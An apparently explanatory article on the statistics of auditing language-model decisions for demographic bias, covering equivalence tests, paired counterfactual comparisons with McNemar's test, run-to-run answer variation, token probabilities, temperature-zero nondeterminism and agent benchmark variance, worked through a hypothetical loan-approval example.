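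### The equivalence test

An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a bias at least as large as some margin, and the tester needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The tester chooses the margin in advance. If it is half a percentage point, the test has to rule out shifts of half a point or more both towards group A and towards group B. Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests", or TOST.

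The tester calculates a confidence interval for the difference, and the test shows equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For a 5% error rate, the tester uses a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. A 90% interval is enough because the true shift can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once. A model whose true shift is exactly half a point towards group B passes only if the whole interval falls short of half a point, which happens at most 5% of the time.

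The sample size follows from the same kind of argument as before. If the true difference is zero, the measured difference will scatter around zero, and it must stay far enough from both ends of the margin to leave room for the interval. For 80% power, it may stray too far 10% of the time in each direction. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard errors above the centre. The margin $m$ must therefore be

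$$m = (1.645 + 1.28)\,\text{SE},$$

which gives

$$n = \frac{8.56\,V}{m^2}.$$

In the loan example, $V$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 0.005, so the test needs about 171,000 applications per group, 9% more than the 157,000 needed to detect a half-point shift. With 171,000 per group, the model passes if the measured difference is less than 0.22 percentage points in either direction. Requiring a 95% confidence interval to fall inside the margin raises the number to about 210,000 per group.

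Singh's sample sizes appear to be too small. His formula uses 0.84 where a true difference of zero requires 1.28, because the measured difference can fall on either side of zero. His sizes therefore give about 60% power, not the stated 80%. In his main example, two compressed versions of a model answered the same 1,000 maths questions, and he calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions. Using 1.28 raises that to about 3,780, which strengthens his conclusion that 1,000 were too few.

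An equivalence test with fewer than about 54,000 applications per group can't show that a bias is smaller than half a percentage point, even if the measured acceptance rates are identical, because the 90% interval would extend more than half a point on each side of zero. With 1,000 per group, the narrowest margin the test could support is 3.7 points.

The loan test also needs more applications if the model has a small bias that the bank would tolerate. Singh notes that the number needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. With a margin of 0.5 points, 80% power takes about 202,000 applications per group if the true difference is 0.1 points, about 495,000 if it is 0.25 points, and about 3.1 million if it is 0.4 points.

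A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. With a million applications per group, a measured difference of 0.2 points is almost three standard errors from zero, and its 90% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32 points. The tester can be confident both that the difference is real and that it is smaller than half a point. Singh's counts imply that 11 of the 1,707 comparisons were both statistically significant and equivalent within 2 points.

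### Choosing the margin

A bias smaller than the margin counts as no bias, so the tester should set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise the tester could easily pick one just wide enough for the model to pass. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

Researchers who do set margins often choose wide ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight leading models were equivalent within 5 points, using 62 questions per model. The paper justifies this margin by the gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and the next tier. A 5-point margin is reasonable for choosing a model, but it is ten times as wide as the half-point margin in the loan example, which would take about 100 times as many questions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study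 of bias in models that grade text, had people rate 250 pairs of texts to check that the paired texts were equal in quality. The ratings showed no significant difference, but failing to find a difference isn't evidence of equality, so the paper also tested for equivalence within 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

*Relative Bias* (2025) instead sets the margin by how much a group of comparison models differ from one another. A bank could use this to show that a model is unusual, but not that it is fair. If all the comparison models favour group B by half a point, a model with the same bias would look normal.

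The bank could instead set the margin from the number of applicants affected, as it would when choosing which shift to detect. If it can tolerate no more than 10,000 extra acceptances in 10 million applications, the margin is 0.1 percentage points, and the test needs about 4.3 million applications per group even if the model has no bias.

A tester who can't do that can still report the narrowest margin the data support, which is the size of the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can report on their own internal computation, takes this approach. With more than 11,000 paired trials, an ordinary test would have flagged effects too small to matter, so the paper reports how large the effect could be. In the loan example, a test with 100,000 applications per group and a measured difference of 0.1 points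 would support a margin of 0.47 points, or up to 47,000 acceptances in 10 million.

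## Comparing two versions of the same case

The loan test needs 157,000 applications per group partly because the two groups consist of different people. By chance, one group may include more applicants with steady incomes, which looks just like bias in the results. A tester can remove this source of noise with a paired comparison, submitting each application twice, once marked as group A and once as group B, with everything else unchanged, and analysing the difference between the two decisions. The test then needs about 31,400 pairs if the decisions differ in 10% of pairs, or about 12,600 if they differ in 4%.

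### How pairing removes noise

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, built such pairs by swapping the patient's gender and first name while keeping all the clinical details the same. Separate runs changed only the gender or only the name, to see which of the two affected the model's decisions.

In the loan test, let $Y_A$ be 1 if the model accepts the group A version of an application and 0 if it rejects it, and let $Y_B$ be the same for the group B version. The difference $Y_B - Y_A$ is 1, 0 or −1, and its average over all pairs is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Pairing therefore measures the same half-point shift as before, but with a smaller variance:

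$$\text{Var}(Y_B - Y_A) = \text{Var}(Y_A) + \text{Var}(Y_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B)$$

The last term comes from expanding the square of the difference. The covariance is the average product of the two decisions' deviations from their own means, and it is positive when both versions tend to get the same decision. It is zero for separate applicants, so the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In a pair, both decisions depend on the same income and debts. If the covariance is 0.20, a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.10 and the tester needs a fifth as many cases.

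Pairing saves nothing if the model decides each version by an independent coin toss, because the covariance is then zero.

### Discordant pairs

For yes-or-no decisions, the tester can get the variance by counting. A discordant pair is one whose two versions receive different decisions. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which the model accepts only the group B version, and $c$ the share in which it accepts only the group A version. The discordance rate is $\psi = b + c$, and the shift is $\delta = b - c$. The squared difference is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other, so its average is $\psi$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, $\psi - \delta^2$, and the sample-size formula becomes

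$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\psi - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The table applies it to the half-point shift.

| Discordance rate | Discordant pairs that favour group B | Pairs needed | Model decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.5% | 6,300 | 12,500 |
| 4% | 56.3% | 12,600 | 25,100 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 20% | 51.3% | 62,800 | 126,000 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 157,000 | 314,000 |

The bottom row is the coin-toss case, and it needs as many decisions as the test with separate applicants.

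The standard test for such data is McNemar's test, published in 1947. If the model has no bias, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either group, so the test checks whether the pairs split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. With 31,400 pairs and 10% discordance, about 3,140 pairs are discordant. The half-point shift means that about 157 more of them favour group B than group A. Chance typically moves this difference by $\sqrt{3140} \approx 56$ in either direction, and the tester reports a shift if the difference exceeds 1.96 times that, or about 110.

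Pairs that agree don't affect this test, because they favour neither group. The tester still needs to count them, because the shift is the surplus divided by the total number of pairs. A surplus of 157 in 31,400 pairs is a shift of half a percentage point.

*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) explains, for clinical trials, that the test's power depends on how unevenly the discordant pairs split, not directly on the shift. With 10% discordance, the half-point shift gives each discordant pair a 52.5% chance of favouring group B. With 4% discordance the chance is 56.3%, and it takes far fewer discordant pairs to detect that imbalance. In the most favourable case, the model changes its decision only because of the bias. Discordance is then 0.5%, every discordant pair favours group B, and about 1,600 pairs are enough, of which about eight are discordant.

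The tester has to guess the discordance rate before the test or measure it in a pilot. A pilot of 1,000 pairs would estimate a 10% rate to within about two percentage points, which puts the required sample size between roughly 25,000 and 38,000 pairs. The tester could also revise the sample size partway through, as trial statisticians do, using the number of discordant pairs without seeing which group is ahead.

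With $n$ pairs and a discordance rate of $\psi$, the minimum detectable effect is about $2.80\sqrt{\psi/n}$. For 10,000 pairs, that is 0.89 points at 10% discordance and 0.56 points at 4%, compared with 2.0 points for 10,000 separate applications per group. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares ways of improving systems that answer questions about videos, reports two gains measured on the same number of questions. The 3.0-point gain was stronger evidence than the 3.5-point gain because the systems behind it disagreed less often.

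Small paired tests can still detect only very large biases. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, plan to use 50 pairs to test whether models refuse requests about some Iraqi communities more often than others. They assume that 15 of the pairs (30%) will be discordant, and calculate that these would have to split about 84% to 16% for the test to have 80% power, which is a difference of about 20 percentage points in refusal rates. Five discordant pairs can never give a significant result at the 5% level, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

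Pairing also reduces the number of test cases needed to show that a bias is absent. If there is no true difference, an equivalence test with a half-point margin needs about 34,200 pairs at 10% discordance, compared with 171,000 applications per group without pairing.

### How often decisions change

Published audits suggest 4% discordance is realistic and 10% is cautious. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, had 11 models make decisions in ten fields, including lending, and swapped names or other demographic details. The swaps changed 2.2% of decisions on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 5%. Each model's figure comes from about 100 pairs or fewer, so by the rule of three even a model with no changes could have a true rate of 3%. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), altering job applications moved 1.6% to 3.2% of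 candidates into or out of the top ten.

Other tests may have much higher discordance rates. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that 1,600 pairs are enough to detect a shift of about 3.1 points, which would correspond to roughly 20% discordance at 80% power. At that rate, detecting a half-point shift takes 62,800 pairs.

### Why the direction matters

Fairness audits often report the discordance rate, which they call the "flip rate", and treat a low one as a good result. Basu and Chakraborty found that trivial rewording, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changed about 5% of decisions. Their demographic flip rates were below that level in every field, and they took this to mean that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. The job-application audit also passes any flip rate under 5%.

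The biased model in the loan example could pass both checks. With a flip rate of 4%, it accepts 2.25% of applicants only as members of group B and 1.75% only as members of group A. That flip rate is below 5%, but the model would still add 50,000 acceptances for group B in 10 million applications.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show how little a small bias adds to the flip rate when the model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the model accepts the two versions of one application with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. The chance that the decisions differ is

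$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_A(1-p_A) + 2p_B(1-p_B)\right] + (p_B-p_A)^2.$$

Half the term in square brackets is how often the model would disagree with itself if it saw the same version twice. The bias adds only its square to the flip rate, so a bias of half a percentage point on every application would raise a flip rate of 10% to 10.0025%, a change that no realistic test could detect. McNemar's test can detect the bias because it uses the direction of each flip, and it needs only one answer per version.

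The share of flips that go against one group also varies widely. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested an auditing method on two standard datasets. In the criminal-justice data, 2.7% of decisions flipped, and 2.65% both flipped and had harmed the person. In the census data, 8.0% of decisions flipped, but only 0.90% both flipped and had harmed the person.

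Audits that compare more than two versions of each case can also mistake noise for bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models loan, hiring and medical profiles under six names each. In an earlier draft, they had compared the spread of scores across the six names with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and read a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But six random scores have a wider range than two, and with normally distributed noise the ratio would be 2.25 without any bias. Similarly, if a model accepts each version at random 10% of the time, two versions get different decisions in 18% of cases, while six versions get a mix of decisions in 47%.

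After correcting the error, they found four hiring tests in which the spread across names was no wider than noise would produce, but the differences between groups were too consistent to be chance. White male names scored lowest in all four. The effect was at most about a third of the typical variation between runs, so they could detect it only by averaging each group's scores over many profiles.

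### Comparing two models on the same cases

Testers also use pairing to compare the accuracy of two models on the same questions. The formulas are the same, but each pair consists of two models' answers to one question. Two models disagree with each other much more often than one model changes its decision when only a name is different, so pairing eliminates fewer test cases.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much less across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was close to the variance of one model's score:

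$$\text{Var}(A - B) \approx p(1-p)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two models' scores on a question and $p$ is their accuracy. Without pairing, the variance would be $2p(1-p)$, so pairing halves the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes about 78,500 questions, the same number needed to compare one model with an exactly known rate. At 90% accuracy, it takes about 28,300.

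Wang explains the pattern by noting that most questions are either easy or hard for models of similar ability. If both models have the same chance $u$ of answering a question correctly, they disagree on it with probability $2u(1-u)$, which is small when $u$ is near 0 or 1. Wang found that a particular U-shaped distribution of $u$ fits the data well, and with that distribution the average over all questions is exactly $p(1-p)$. At 50% accuracy, the models disagree on 25% of questions, whereas two models guessing independently would disagree on 50%.

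Detecting the 3-point difference in Miller's worked example takes about 2,180 questions at 50% accuracy under Wang's rule, more than twice Miller's 969. Wang's rule covers single right-or-wrong answers, whereas Miller's figure uses probabilities.

The rule has exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing and their answers are closer to independent. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and he doesn't adjust for related questions. A bank comparing two loan models should therefore measure how often they disagree on its own applications.

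*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar reduction in the number of questions needed on a public leaderboard. Across 40 pairs of models, an unpaired test would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one (range 1.3 to 5.4). Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's own sample-size formula is for paired data.

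In one of his examples, two models' scores differed by 0.46 percentage points over 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, so only the approximate result was significant at the 5% level. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. Judging from these results, the two models disagreed on only about 5.5% of questions. If they had disagreed on 25%, the same power would have required more than 90,000 questions.

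Card and colleagues simulated a similar comparison, in which 500 test items gave about 25% power and 2,000 gave nearly 80%. If the two models had agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 would have been enough.

Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut for planning paired tests, which multiplies the sample size for separate groups by one minus the correlation. In his example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions, but the correct answer is 1,028. The error comes from starting with 736, the number for comparing one rate with a known value. Two separate groups need about 1,470 each, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the right answer.

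To find out whether an update has removed the bias, the bank has to submit both versions of each application to both models and compare the two shifts. Comparing only the models' acceptance rates doesn't show whether either model is biased. If the two models' flips are unrelated, the variances of the shifts add up, so with 10% discordance in each model, detecting a half-point change in the bias takes about 62,800 applications and four decisions on each.

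### Borderline cases

A tester can further reduce the number of cases needed by choosing applications near the model's acceptance threshold, because changing the group marker will rarely change the decision on a very weak or very strong application. In the hiring audit described above, closeness to the threshold predicted fairly well which decisions would flip. A randomly chosen flipped decision was closer to the threshold than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 88% of the time.

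A simple model of this effect treats the bias as a constant push on the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability of accepting a particular application. A small push $\beta$ then changes the probability by about

$$\Delta p \approx \beta\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an application with a 50% chance of acceptance and 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. A push of 0.02 moves the first application from 50% to 50.5% and the second from 95% to 95.09%, about a fifth as far.

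Detecting the push takes about five times as many trials with strong applications as with borderline ones. The shift is one-fifth the size, which alone would require 25 times as many trials, but the variance of the decisions is also about one-fifth as large. If the model's answers to the two versions vary independently, the test needs about 157,000 pairs of borderline applications or 830,000 pairs of strong ones.

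A real pool contains both borderline and clear applications. Suppose 20% of applications have a 50% chance of acceptance, 40% have a 95% chance and 40% have a 5% chance. The overall acceptance rate is 50%, as in the loan example. Raising it by half a percentage point takes a push of about 0.057, which moves borderline applications by 1.42 percentage points and clear ones by 0.27. Detecting that push takes about 55,300 pairs drawn from the whole pool, or about 19,500 if all of them are borderline.

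The borderline test would measure a shift of 1.42 points, nearly three times the true average. Applying that figure to 10 million applications would predict 142,000 extra acceptances instead of 50,000. To get the true average, the tester has to weight the shift in each kind of application by its share of the real pool, which gives 0.2 × 1.42 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.5 points.

A tester who examines only borderline cases has to infer the 0.27 by assuming a constant push, and that assumption could easily be wrong. For example, a model might treat the group marker as a sign of fraud only when an applicant's finances look unusually good. A borderline test would then miss the bias, because it would be concentrated in strong applications.

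The tester has to measure both borderline and other applications to avoid relying on the assumption. The most efficient plan uses about 47,300 pairs, just over a third of them borderline. That is only 14% fewer than testing the real mix, so most of the saving from borderline cases depends on the assumption. Borderline cases are most useful for detecting whether a bias exists, since a shift in any part of the pool would show that.

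The tester can find borderline applications by running the model several times on each one, but must then collect new answers for the test, because reusing the old ones can bias the result. Suppose the tester picks applications that the model rejected in their group A version and compares those rejections with new answers to the group B version. Some of the rejections happened by chance, so group B would appear to do better even if the model ignored the marker.

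## Randomness in the model's own answers

A language model can accept a loan application on one run and reject the same application on the next. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If an application has a 50% chance of acceptance, the model will accept it in about half of a long series of identical requests.

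Randomness in the model's answers adds noise to a test. A tester can reduce this noise without new applicants by asking the same question again or, with some models, by reading the probability of "accept" directly. Only testing more applicants can reduce the noise that comes from which applicants happen to be in the sample.

### Case variation and answer variation

Let $p_i$ be the model's probability of accepting application $i$. The variance of a single decision on a randomly drawn application is the sum of two parts:

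$$V = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

The noise in the test results has two parts. Case variation comes from which applications the tester happened to draw, and answer variation comes from the model answering the same application differently on different runs. Some papers call these data noise and prediction noise.

In the earlier pool of borderline and clear applications, case variation is 0.162 and answer variation is 0.088, which add up to 0.25. The whole 0.25 would be answer variation if every application had a 50% chance of being accepted, and case variation if the model always accepted half the applications and always rejected the rest. These three pools can't be told apart with only one answer per application.

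If the tester gets $K$ answers to each application and averages them, the variance becomes

$$V_K = \text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}.$$

Asking the model about each application $K$ times and averaging the answers divides only the variance from randomness in its answers by $K$. The average still counts as one result per application, because treating each answer as a separate case would make the standard error wrong.

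In Miller's example, $p_i$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so case variation is 1/12 and answer variation is 1/6. Using two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third. Four answers reduce it by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Adding new questions would have reduced the noise faster. Sampling two answers per question doubles the number of model calls and cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would cut it by half. In another of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5. Using the same number of calls to ask 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2.

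### Which part is larger

Comparing two versions of the same case removes most of the case variation but none of the answer variation, because the random draws for the two versions are independent. With the constant push assumed earlier, almost all the noise in a paired test on the mixed pool comes from the model's random answers. The true differences between versions have a variance of about 0.00002, compared with 0.176 for the answer variation of the two versions together.

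Wang found the same tendency, though less extreme, when comparing pairs of models on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from case variation was typically less than half the standard error from answer variation. Variance is the square of the standard error, so case variation made up less than a fifth of the total variance. Wang also compared training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. The standard error from case variation was about one-sixth of that from answer variation.

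With that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question cuts the total standard error to about a quarter. The tester can then detect the same difference with about one-eighteenth as many questions, but nearly twice as many calls to the model. In one comparison, Wang averaged results over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). The measured difference rose from 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level, to 3.5.

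Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached a more discouraging result in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two different prompts. For the median model, variation between repeated answers made up only about a quarter of the total variance, and unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14%. For the model with the most variable answers, the reduction would have been 23%. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out.

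The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in each model's own score, where nothing cancels the differences in difficulty between problems. They also ran most of the models at a low temperature, which makes answers less random. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that answer variation was larger than case variation at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

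Neither study covers decisions such as loans, which have no correct answer, so the bank has to measure the split on its own applications. That takes at least two answers per case, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three.

The tester must also correct for the noise left in each average. Suppose the true differences between the two versions of each application have a standard deviation of 5 points and all the probabilities are near 50%. With five answers per version, the measured differences would have a standard deviation of about 32 points, nearly all of it from randomness in the answers. Subtracting the estimated answer variation, divided by $K$, removes this excess on average. On MATH500 with five answers per question, Wang found that uncorrected estimates had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

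### More answers or more applications

To see how much repetition helps in the loan test, suppose both applications in every pair have close to a 50% chance of acceptance. The model favours group B by half a percentage point on average, but the difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the model favours group B by several points on some applications and group A by several points on others.

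The case variation of the difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. The answer variation is 0.25 for each version, or 0.5 for the pair. Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons with repeated answers gives

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(0.0025 + 0.5/K)}{0.005^2}.$$

| Answers per version | Pairs needed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,000 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 16,500 | 330,000 |
| 50 | 3,920 | 392,000 |
| 200 | 1,570 | 628,000 |

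Collecting more answers to each version of an application reduces the number of pairs the test needs, but never the number of calls. Going from one answer per version to ten cuts the number of pairs by almost 90% and adds only about 4% more calls. Going from one to 200 cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 100 and doubles the number of calls. The test still needs at least 785 pairs however many answers the tester collects, because the bias differs from one application to another.

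This minimum depends heavily on the assumed spread of the true differences. With a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, it would be about 3,140 pairs. If the bias were the same on every application, there would be no minimum, and the tester could in principle ask about a single pair 157,000 times. But the tester would need to try other applications to find out that the bias was the same.

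The best number of answers depends on what a new case costs. If software generates applications for almost nothing, one answer each is the cheapest plan. If a loan officer has to write or check every application, repetition is worth more. Zhou and colleagues give the formula for the cheapest number of answers per case:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{answer variation}}{\text{case variation}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a case}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}$$

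In the loan test, the ratio of the two variances is 200. If preparing a pair costs ten times as much as getting one answer to each version, the best plan is to get about 45 answers per version on roughly 4,270 pairs. This plan costs about a seventh as much as the plan with one answer per version.

On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the variance ratio was only about 0.3. They estimate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about as much as 3.5 answers. But the number of runs must be a whole number, so a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven answers.

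The tester can also vary the number of repetitions from case to case. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between testing new tasks and repeating some of them, and use disagreements between repeated runs to bound the error. When the runs mostly agree, the method gives a narrower confidence interval. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it narrowed the intervals by a median of 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling that used the same 1,100 outputs per model configuration.

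If a claim covers only the tested applications, variation between cases adds no uncertainty, and repetition can reduce all of the remaining noise. With 1,000 pairs, about 157 answers per version would be enough to detect an average half-point shift on those pairs. That takes 314,000 calls, about as many as the test with one answer per version, but the result might not hold for the next 1,000 applicants.

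### Reading the probability directly

If the prompt makes the model reply with a single word, its probability of accepting the application is the probability of "accept" as the first token. A tester who can read that probability gets $p_i$ exactly from one call per version, instead of estimating it from many repeated answers.

In the loan test, only the case variation of 0.0025 remains:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0025}{0.005^2} \approx 785$$

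Removing the randomness in the model's answers cuts the test from 158,000 pairs and 316,000 calls to 785 pairs and 1,570 calls, a larger reduction than any other technique achieves in the loan example. The reduction is this large because the applications are all borderline, which makes the answers as random as they can be. If the model's probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%, there would be little answer variation to remove.

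In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used this method to study bias in their company's own model. They used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no decision questions, including several about loans and mortgages. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the next token was "yes". They also checked that "yes" and "no" together had an average probability above 99%, because the measurement would be unreliable if the model often began its reply another way.

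They then divided the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", and converted the result to log-odds. They found that Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people in some settings and disfavoured people over 60. A score of 1.0 on this scale would raise an acceptance probability of 50% to 73%. The half-percentage-point shift in the loan example corresponds to a score of 0.02.

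A model's first token doesn't always match the decision it goes on to write. A reply may begin with "Sure" or with a refusal, and software that compares only the probabilities of the listed answers will still pick one. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers in six models. On survey questions about public issues, the most probable first token differed from the written answer up to 66% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 chat model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the mismatch rate ranged from 9% to 51%, and was generally lower in the larger or newer models of each family. These are old models, but even a 9% mismatch rate would be far too high for detecting a half-point shift, unless the mismatches affected both groups equally. A tester should check the probabilities against a sample of written decisions before relying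 on them.

The method doesn't work when a model reasons before it answers, as many current models do. The decision then depends on the reasoning, which varies from run to run. The probability of "accept" at the end of one chain of reasoning applies only to that chain, which may already have determined the answer. To find the overall probability, the tester would have to average over many chains, which again requires repeated runs.

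The tester also needs an interface that shows the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. In both situations, Miller recommends repeating the questions until the remaining variation in the answers is small compared with the variation between cases. With borderline loan applications, that would take far more than 200 answers per version, so a tester who pays per call would do better to collect more applications.

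### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

The temperature setting controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Setting the temperature to zero therefore seems like a simple way to eliminate variation in the answers.

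Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the tester measures. If the model replies with a single word, it accepts every application whose probability of acceptance is above 50% and rejects the others. The measured shift is then the share of applications that the group marker moves across the 50% line, which can be very different from the average change in probability.

For example, suppose the marker adds half a point to every application's chance of acceptance. At a temperature of 1, the shift is half a percentage point whatever the applications are like. At temperature zero, it depends on where they lie:

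| Acceptance probabilities of the group A versions | Shift at temperature 1 | Shift at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 45% to 55% | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Evenly spread from 0% to 99.5% | 0.5 points | about 0.5 points |
| All between 60% and 90% | 0.5 points | none |

A bank that runs its model at temperature zero should test it at temperature zero, because those are the decisions its customers will get. If a bank runs the model at temperature 1 but tests it at zero, it could find a bias ten times too large or miss the bias completely. A bank that combines several answers into one decision should test the combined decision. Taking the majority of five answers, for example, increases a shift of 0.5 percentage points on a borderline application to about 0.9 points.

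A lower temperature may not reduce the total noise. In Miller's first example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, case variation is 1/12 and answer variation is 1/6. At zero, the answer variation disappears but the case variation triples to 1/4, so the total for one answer per question stays at 1/4. Repeating each question would have reduced the answer variation, but it can't reduce the case variation. In a second example, where the probability is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, lowering the temperature to zero also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

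Models that companies run on shared servers still vary in their answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model from the Qwen family at temperature zero. The replies included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

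Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently even when it always picks the likeliest token. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds the numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester can't see or control. The resulting small differences can change which token is likeliest, and the texts diverge from there.

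Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's answers vary because batch size changes the order of additions, and that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed, plays no part when the model produces text. It points out that a graphics processor repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result. When the company rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

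These rounding differences have less chance to build up in a one-word loan decision than in a 1,000-token reply. They can still change the decision when "accept" and "reject" are almost equally likely, and a test made up of borderline applications contains many such cases. To measure how much the decisions vary, a tester has to send some requests twice.

Some interfaces don't offer the choice. Zhou and colleagues report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, didn't accept a temperature setting.

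### Agents

Answer variation is a bigger practical problem for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference can change the outcome. Each run also costs much more than a one-word answer.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much models' scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination at two temperatures, one of them zero. Each of the 12 set-ups attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. The standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

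Setting the temperature to zero changed some of the scores but didn't make them steadier. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, while another scored about 64% at both of its settings. Runs still diverged at temperature zero, but later. In one case, two runs produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens before one turned to searching for a particular piece of code and the other to checking the source code more widely. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task.

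To compare two agents, the tester can treat each run's score as a single measurement. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run, the number of runs per agent is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points between two agents takes 9 runs per agent, detecting 1 point takes 36, and detecting half a point takes 142. Each run covers 500 tasks, so the half-point comparison would need 142,000 attempts, more than twice as many as in their whole study. Detecting half a point would take 31 runs per agent at the lowest standard deviation they measured and 204 at the highest.

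These runs would detect a difference only on the same 500 tasks, because repeating the tasks does not measure case variation. For this reason, Wang criticises evaluations whose only error bar is the spread between runs. He estimates that on SWE-bench Verified the standard error from case variation is a sixth of that from answer variation. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points for each agent, case variation would add a standard error of about 0.35 points to the difference, however many runs the tester makes. The smallest difference that the 500 tasks could then reliably show for software problems in general is about 1 point. Wang's estimate comes from closely related models, and the limit would probably be higher for two unrelated agents.

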